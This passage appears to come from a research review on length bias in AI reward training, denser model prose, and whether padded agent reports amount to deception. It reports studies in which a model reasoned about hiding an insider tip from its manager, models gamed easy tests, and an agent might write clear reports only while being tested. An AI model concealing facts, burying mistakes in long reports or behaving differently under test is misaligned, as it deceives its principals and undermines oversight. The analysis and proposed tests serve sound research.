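The theorem shows only that a fixed test can mislead. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark predicted the quality of the resulting policies fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 under PPO. The proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, a developer can reweight them by exp(reward/β) to estimate what training will do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy writes answers that the starting model almost never wrote.

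They found this problem when they re-tested two published corrections. The first fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score, somewhat as FiMi-RM does during training. Across all answers to all prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a reward model picking an answer compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. When the five reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correction lowered the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 67.9% for one model and changed it by less than a percentage point for the others. The second correction, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal activity. On open-ended instructions, it brought the correlation within prompts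 closer to zero for all five models.

FiMi-RM also measures its correlation across batches that mix prompts, so it could leave a similar bias among responses to the same prompt. The win rates of policies trained with it suggest that any such bias did not outweigh the gains.

### What to measure, and who has measured it

A developer can find out which outcome has occurred by looking at the trained policies. The procedure is to train one policy with the correction and one without, or at least have each reward model pick the best of many answers, and then compare the averages:

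change in a feature = average with the correction − average without it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that these changes and the change in true quality are enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by the same changes. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two or more unrelated starting models, because the starting model can determine the result.

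Applying the procedure is harder than proving that it works. Somebody has to list the unwanted features in advance, and a policy can exploit one that isn't on the list, so a developer can claim only that nothing on the list got worse. Measuring true quality is also difficult, because for work that no program can check, the developer would have to rely on biased judgements from people or another model.

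None of the 30 papers in the survey reports enough to establish an uncontaminated success. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. The methods tested in these five include the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues and a version of DPO with a length penalty by Park and colleagues, whose win rate on the Reddit summaries dropped from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. For two of the five, the evidence of harm comes from the re-test by Lamparth and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop one of the two corrections, that of Fein and colleagues. Another twelve papers report that the trained policy improved, but don't say enough about what else changed. These include the papers on ODIN, FiMi-RM, the method of Kim and colleagues and response-conditioned comparison. The other 13 either don't measure the correction's effect on the policy's quality or don't isolate it.

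None of the 30 studies measured the trained policy's confidence, so a developer choosing among these methods can't yet tell which would have avoided the loss of accuracy in the GRPO experiment. Many of the policies probably did improve, and nearly all of the researchers were working before anyone had asked for such measurements.

### Text that is shorter and harder to read

Density is another feature that may change when length comes down. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty in reading. The main ones were:

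- Rare word sequences. Readers slow down at words they can't predict, so the researchers counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large reference collection, and measured how unpredictable the text was overall.
- Long dependencies, where words that belong together, such as a subject and its verb, stand far apart. The reader has to hold the first in memory until the second arrives.
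- Relative clauses without "that", as in "the job you hate".
- Three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator". The reader has to work out which noun modifies which.
- Nouns turned into verbs, as in "calendar it".
- Lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail."

Using nouns as verbs and using metaphors can both save words. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and "the bug bites" is shorter than "the bug causes a problem in certain cases".

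Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models. The models held casual conversations, discussed repairs to real software projects and wrote school essays, although some of the small models did only some of these tasks.

A construction might be frequent because of the subject, since a discussion of software needs some stacked nouns. To hold the meaning fixed, the researchers machine-translated every sentence into Japanese and back into English, then compared the two versions. If a construction became rarer, the model had presumably chosen it over a more ordinary way to say the same thing. Rare word sequences became less common in almost all of the frontier models' text, and nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects mostly did too. Relative clauses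 without "that" became rarer, while those with "that" became more common, so the models seem to prefer leaving out the optional word.

Machine translation makes any text more conventional, so some of the drop would occur regardless of who wrote the original. The small Llama models provide a partial check, because their text changed much less. Among three versions of Olmo, the base model's text changed least, the text from the version trained to follow instructions changed more, and the text from the version trained to reason changed most. This suggests that later training adds the difficult constructions, although it can't show which part of the training adds them.

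The comparison with human writing supports the same conclusion, but it is less complete. Clark and colleagues compared the models' conversations with film subtitles, their software discussions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and their essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students. In the essays, all nine frontier models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than the students did. There are no human figures for these two features, or for nouns used as verbs, in conversation or software. In conversation, most of the nine models also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that" than the subtitles did. However, film dialogue is unusually simple, and a careful human adviser might also write more densely than a film character speaks.

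The trend is not inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons across the features and settings, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap.

### How a penalty teaches a model to drop words

Clark and colleagues also tested whether a charge for length could produce such habits. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, structured descriptions of events and trained it with reinforcement learning to turn each into one English sentence. Many of the events had a longer and a shorter correct version, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". The reward was

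reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

Both versions count as correct, so their rewards differ only by the length penalty. Under the best possible policy, this penalty multiplies the odds of the shorter version by exp(λ × tokens saved / β). With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.04, leaving out one "that" multiplies the odds by exp(2.5), or about 12.

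In the experiment, the share of short versions rose with the penalty, more gradually when the researchers kept the KL term. Without the KL term, the models used the short version more than 98% of the time for both kinds of sentence with an optional "that", at every penalty they tried. People use both versions, and tend to include "that" when the words after it are harder to predict. The trained models also dropped "that" in constructions this training had not covered, such as "sure that" and "so that". Of four unrelated choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only in models trained without the KL term.

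This kind of penalty penalizes helpful words and padding equally. The sentences in the experiment contained no padding, so the model used fewer tokens wherever the grammar allowed. In a long answer, a model could cut a needless paragraph instead, and the result might be easier to read. A phrase like "the book the professor wrote" is also not hard to follow. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to do so, but it does not show that the penalty makes prose as dense as that of some frontier models.

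Clark and colleagues hypothesize that this density comes mainly from training on mathematics and code, where a program checks the result and nobody has to understand the text. They consider human approval a less likely source because it has tended to reward longer answers. They couldn't confirm this because they couldn't observe frontier models during training. If they are right, human approval could add to a reader's work by making answers longer, and automatic checks could add to it by making them denser.

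The study also measures features of text, not what readers understand. Nobody timed people reading the models' answers or asked them questions about what they had read. The study's paraphrases would make such an experiment fairly easy. Once someone had removed the translation errors, half of the readers could get the original answers and half the versions translated into Japanese and back.

### Fewer words, same load

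At 240 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes 100 seconds to read. If a length penalty cuts it to 300 words but makes the prose so dense that the reader slows to 180 words a minute, it still takes 100 seconds. A developer who counts only tokens would record a 25% improvement, even though the reader saves no time. The speed of 180 is invented for this example, and many shorter answers surely do save time.

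Reading time also doesn't include the work of deciding what to check. Suppose an assistant could tell the manager with the hosting contract, "The notice period is probably sixty days, but I haven't seen the side letter." A length penalty might reduce this to "The notice period is sixty days." Cutting those eight words saves the manager about two seconds, but if the side letter sets a ninety-day period, they were the only sign that somebody needed to look at it.

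## Whether overload requires an intent to conceal

In the last example, a length penalty removed the only warning about the side letter, although nobody wanted to hide it. Training that makes reports longer could hide mistakes just as innocently. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Judges give answers more credit for length than the content deserves.
2. Training on their judgements turns this preference into much longer answers.
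3. The extra text makes it harder for the principal to check the work.
4. None of these steps requires a developer, a rater or a model to aim at concealing anything.

If all four are true, training on human approval can lead an agent to overload its principal by accident. An agent could still bury a mistake on purpose.

### Objections to the premises

Many judges over-reward length, but some newer ones don't. In Soumik's test, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for padding, although other judges did. The newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested marked padded solutions down. If a developer relies on judges that don't favor padding, training has little length bias to amplify. But even an evaluator who dislikes long logs can reward them out of distrust, as in overjustification.

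Answers may also have grown longer for reasons unrelated to human approval. Liu, Chen and colleagues traced part of the growth to a division by answer length in the training code. They suspect that developers carried this step over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division only keeps the numbers stable. If so, a leftover line of code has been making wrong answers longer. This weakens the argument that human approval caused the growth, but it supports the claim that overload can occur without anyone intending to conceal anything.

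The premise about checking is the weakest, because no experiment has shown that padding alone makes readers miss more mistakes. The best defense of it is that readers in the studies of explanations always had time to read all the text. The premise is plausible, but it still needs to be tested on readers who are short of time.

Critics can also dispute the claim that nobody aims at concealment. Training favours whatever evaluators approve. If long reports score well partly because evaluators overlook the mistakes in them, then training has in effect selected for concealment, and "accident" seems too mild a word. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as an aim.

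### Intended effects and side effects

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of intent for AI agents. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome when it would be willing to act differently if that outcome were certain to happen anyway (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*).

A war game illustrates how to identify an intention. An enemy attacks only armies that look weak. A weak army gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for retreating, which suits it better than defending. If it defends, it looks strong, avoids an attack and gets 2 points. If it retreats, the enemy attacks and it gets 1 point. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the army would retreat and get 3 points, so it defends with the intention of preventing an attack.

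Under one definition, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes that person's decision and the person has a false belief that the agent doesn't share. A model that hasn't noticed a mistake in its own work therefore can't deceive anyone about that mistake, however long its report is.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refined the definition and used it to separate intended effects from side effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were certain to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

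Stated formally, an agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

average utility of π ≤ average utility of π′ when the outcome is fixed as π would have caused it

An agent can also have several reasons at once. In that case, we fix a group of outcomes together, including only those needed to satisfy the inequality.

Suppose an agent knows that its work contains a mistake. A busy reader would miss the mistake in a 600-word report but notice it in a 150-word one. The table gives invented approval scores under three kinds of evaluation.

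| What earns approval | Long report | Short report | Short report if the reader is certain to miss the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| No visible mistake | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If approval depends only on length, the agent would write the long report even if the reader were certain to miss the mistake. The reader missing it is then a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car. If approval depends only on the mistakes the reader sees, the short report would do just as well once the reader was certain to miss the mistake, so the agent intended the reader to miss it. If approval depends on both, guaranteeing that the reader misses the mistake raises the short report's score to 5, and also guaranteeing the credit for length raises it to 6, so the agent intended both.

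These verdicts assume an agent that weighs its options, which a trained model may not do. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

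They tried this on GPT-4, then a leading model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, the model had intended to get the user an ambulance.

The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. It more likely refused because the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

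Another of their examples shows that an agent may not intend what its training rewarded. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a video game level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. Training had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, but by this definition it had never intended to do so. Similarly, a model could pad its reports because padding hid mistakes from raters during training, without intending to hide anything now.

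### Behaviour selected because it misleads

Biologists need an account of deception that doesn't involve intentions. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another species, then eat the males that respond, and presumably have no thoughts about what the males believe. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deception by function, meaning the effect that explains why a trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump blood because hearts evolved for pumping. On their view, something is deceptive if its function is to misinform others or keep them from learning something, and it succeeds.

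Artiga and Paternotte's account excludes honest mistakes. A monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misleads the group, but alarm calls exist because they are usually right. The account also doesn't require the deceiver to benefit, whereas the survey *AI Deception* (2025) sets intention aside but requires an outcome that benefits the AI system.

Training selects outputs roughly as evolution selects traits, so under the functional view we have to ask why padding won approval. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are wrong. Padding raises approval of right answers from 80% to 85% and of wrong answers from 40% to 60%. It therefore gains

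0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 percentage points

If evaluators like length equally in right and wrong answers, 5 of the 20 points come from that preference and the other 15 come from mistakes they would otherwise have caught. Hidden mistakes then account for 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 of the 9.5 points. The functional definition doesn't specify how large this share must be before hiding mistakes counts as the function of padding.

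The critics are partly right, because approval training can produce behaviour that is deceptive in the functional sense. The programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where training rewarded passing two easy tests, may be an example. But selection doesn't give anyone the aim of deceiving, so the fourth premise holds as a claim about intent, though it would often be false as a claim about function.

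*The Polite Liar* (2025) puts approval-trained models in a category between error and deceit. It argues that training makes them indifferent to truth because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which shows whether an answer is true. This goes too far, because raters do mark down mistakes they notice. Indifference better describes what training encourages when raters can't check the answer.

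The functional view also has difficulties. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, points to senders and receivers who cooperate fully over a limited channel. For example, a contract summary might leave out an exception that almost never applies, because the reader prefers a short text that is occasionally wrong to a long one that never is. It would be odd to call this summary deceptive. A defender of the functional view could reply that the summary's function is to save time, and that the occasional false belief is a by-product.

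### Four reports that are too long

The table applies both accounts to four cases.

| Case | Does it intend to conceal? | Is it deceptive in the functional sense? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent pads every report equally | No | Only if padding won approval by hiding mistakes |
| An agent pads most where its work is weak | Unclear without further tests | Only if this pattern won approval by hiding weak work |
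| An agent reasons about burying a fact and then writes a long report | Yes, if the reasoning determines the report | Yes, if the reader misses the fact |
| A firm buries a liability in a long disclosure | Yes | Yes, if customers miss it |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts a scale from animal research that fits the three agents. An agent that pads all its work equally resembles a stick insect, which can't stop looking like a twig. An agent that pads its weak work may resemble a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog could have learned that whining opens the door without understanding what its owner thinks. This explanation becomes more likely if the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical. An agent that reasons about how to bury a fact is closer to a poker player who bluffs, because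 the player acts on what an opponent will believe.

Written reasoning may not settle the third case, though it seems to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model managing a share portfolio got an insider tip and later had to report to its manager. In some runs, the model wrote "I can't admit to acting on insider information" in its reasoning, then planned how to avoid suspicion.

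Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, repeated the scenario with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. With positively worded questions, telling Gemma to maximise returns raised its preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment protected the gains and by 3 points when concealment would forfeit them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. If the models had concealed the tip to protect the profit, the instruction should have lowered their preference for concealment when it would forfeit the gains. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that a goal that appears in the text need not be what drives the behaviour.

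### Why a firm might disclose too much

A firm's case is clearer because it can gain directly from overload. Persson (2018), in *Attention manipulation and information overload*, models a firm that must disclose an unfavourable fact about its product but can add irrelevant items at a small cost each. The customer has time to study only two items and will buy unless they learn something bad. Persson proves that as the cost of adding items approaches zero, the firm adds more and more of them and the customer does worse.

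Some invented numbers show why. A sale earns the firm £100, and a customer who studies the unfavourable fact walks away half the time. If the disclosure has N items, at least two, and the customer picks two at random, the chance of studying the fact is 2/N. The firm's expected gain is

100 × (1 − 1/N) − cost per extra item × (N − 1)

The table gives the firm's best choice at each cost.

| Cost per extra item | Items in the disclosure | Chance that the customer studies the fact | Firm's expected gain |
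|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 1 | 100% | £50 |
| £4 | 5 | 40% | £64 |
| £1 | 10 | 20% | £81 |
| 1p | 100 | 2% | £98 |

In Persson's full model, the customer can also spend effort finding out which items matter before studying any, but this isn't worthwhile when there are enough irrelevant items.

The firm meets the test for intent. It adds nine irrelevant items at £1 each and expects to gain £81. If the customer were certain to overlook the fact anyway, a one-item disclosure would earn the full £100, so the firm adds the other nine only to keep the customer from noticing the fact.

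The firm benefits from a long disclosure only when the customer would buy by default. If the customer needs persuading, the firm instead draws attention to the product's best features and works hard to explain them.

Overload can also arise without any intent to conceal. Persson shows that when many firms compete for a customer's attention, messages that are cheap to send eventually make the customer stop sorting good offers from bad, although no firm wants this. Persson compares the effect to pollution, and it resembles the crowding in Anderson and de Palma's model.

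We can't infer intent from length alone. Persson cites an analysis of checking accounts at the ten largest US banks, in which the median disclosure was 111 pages long and no bank put the key facts about its fees on one page. This fits the model of deliberate overload, but cautious lawyers could also produce disclosures that long. Better evidence of intent would be that banks with worse fees write longer disclosures than banks with similar products and better fees.

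### Tests for burying

The same comparison would work for an AI agent. Researchers could give it a task with a planted fact that is either harmless or damaging, and measure the length of its report. Bad news often takes more explaining, so the harmless fact should take just as much explaining. They should also record where the fact appears, because an agent can bury it deep in the report without making the report longer.

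If an agent's reports get longer when the fact is damaging, the agent may be burying it, or it may just write more whenever its work has gone badly. To distinguish these, researchers could tell the agent that the reader goes through every line. Extra text can't hide anything from such a reader, so an agent that adds text to hide things should stop adding it. The table uses invented numbers to show the report lengths, in words, that we might expect from three agents.

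| Agent | Harmless fact, hurried reader | Damaging fact, hurried reader | Damaging fact, thorough reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pads every report equally | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Writes more when its work is weak | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Buries damaging facts | 300 | 600 | 300 |

An honest agent that adapts to its readers would probably do the reverse and write less for the hurried reader.

Shkolnikov ran a similar test on concealment, though not on length. The models had to tell a manager, Amy, whether they had received inside information before a trade. In one version, Amy knew nothing about where the trade came from. In the other, she had already heard about the tip. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

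The effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, but only 8 for Gemma and 1 for Qwen with negatively framed ones. A test on length would need several wordings too, and many runs of each, since a single long report about a bad result can occur by chance.

Telling an agent that the reader already knows the fact would be a poor test of length, because an honest writer would also write less for a reader who needs less explained. Even describing a thorough reader could have an unwanted effect, as the added sentence about the explosive did. The agent might take the description as a request for care and write more. Researchers could measure this effect by describing the same thorough reader in the reports with harmless facts.

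Another test, based on Persson's model, is to change the manager's default decision. An agent that uses length to hide things should write long reports for a manager who approves work unless something looks wrong, and clear ones for a manager who rejects work unless persuaded. An agent that pads out of habit would write the same report for both.

### Longer answers when a model is unsure or wrong

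Models write more when their work is weak, at least in some settings. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were no more than three words. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose answers 29% of the time on average. One model, asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

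Verbose answers contained about 12 percentage points less of the correct answer on average, even though longer answers have more room to include it. They also came with more uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues measured from the probabilities the models assigned to their own words or from the variation between repeated answers. The researchers call this pattern verbosity compensation and compare it to the way people hesitate.

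The study's explanation is that when a model is unsure, no informative word is clearly the most likely first word. The model starts with something safe, such as part of the question, and then has to keep going to finish the sentence. This explanation doesn't involve a reader. But a limit of three tokens is very strict, so the study is weak evidence about full reports. Hard questions could also cause both the extra words and the errors.

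Later studies found a similar pattern in reasoning models, whose answers are far longer. On mathematics problems, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,118 characters of reasoning when it got a medical question wrong and 3,648 when it got one right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested models on what people believe, DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers also tended to be long, though the pattern was weaker on one benchmark.

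Difficulty can't fully explain why wrong answers are longer. *ShorterBetter* (2025) had two small DeepSeek models answer each of 150 mathematics problems ten times and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. On the same problem, wrong answers were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. Some very long answers are wrong only because they hit a length limit, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found the pattern in complete answers too. It was stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained only on examples.

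None of this shows an intent to conceal. A model that can't find a solution keeps trying, which takes more text, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that wrong answers contain more hedges and more words such as "alternatively". The division by answer length in the training code may add to the difference between wrong and right answers. In much mathematics training, a program grades only the final answer, so there is no reader for long reasoning to mislead, and hiding a mistake is neither the purpose of the length nor an effect that the training rewards.

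*Medical Reasoning in LLMs* suggests that long explanations may reflect either uncertainty or an attempt to rationalise a wrong conclusion. The difference in length is consistent with both. Researchers would have to vary the information the model has about its reader to tell the two apart, and none of these studies did.

The pattern can still harm a principal. Suppose a reviewer reads the first 1,500 tokens of every reasoning trace. They would see half of a 3,000-token trace that leads to a right answer but only a quarter of a 6,000-token trace that leads to a wrong one, so they would read the smallest share of the traces that most need checking.

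However, a reviewer who knows about the pattern can use it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends length as a practical sign of a failed answer. Length may become a less useful sign if developers train models to be brief. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty made answers shorter, but more of them were wrong.

### What intent changes for the principal

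A manager who misses a ninety-day notice period because the report was too long loses the same amount whether the length came from habit or from an intent to hide the notice period. Intent does affect who is to blame and how to prevent similar losses.

If an agent pads every report, its developer can measure the padding and change the reward. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about flattery, which tests can detect and ordinary training can probably reduce. But an agent that deceives strategically might recognise a test and write short, clear reports until it ends. Its principal would need checks that don't depend on its cooperation, such as auditing some of the work at random or having a separate system summarise the raw log.

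Persson's results also imply different remedies for accidental and deliberate overload. Limiting the number of messages helps when many senders overload a reader by accident. When one sender does it on purpose, a rule about format may be needed, such as requiring the worst fact to come first. But a firm can respond by complicating the product itself, as when a landlord splits the rent into separate fees for maintenance, parking and laundry. Similarly, an agent required to describe each code change in one paragraph could split a doubtful change into twenty small ones.

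The definition of intent by Ward and colleagues covers what lawyers call direct intent, where someone wants the outcome. People can also be to blame for what they intend indirectly, which includes the almost certain side effects of what they want. Suppose a developer knows that a training method will produce padded reports that hide mistakes, and uses it anyway because the ratings are better. The developer doesn't want the mistakes hidden, but is still responsible. A rater who preferred the longer of two answers and never learned how that choice would affect the model is much less to blame.

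A principal can adopt safeguards against overload without first deciding whether it was intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes rules for research on deceptive systems that depend on how much harm a system could do, whatever the researchers intend. The idea comes from biosafety laboratories, where the precautions depend on the germ. Similarly, a principal could decide how closely to check a report based on how much harm a missed mistake would do.
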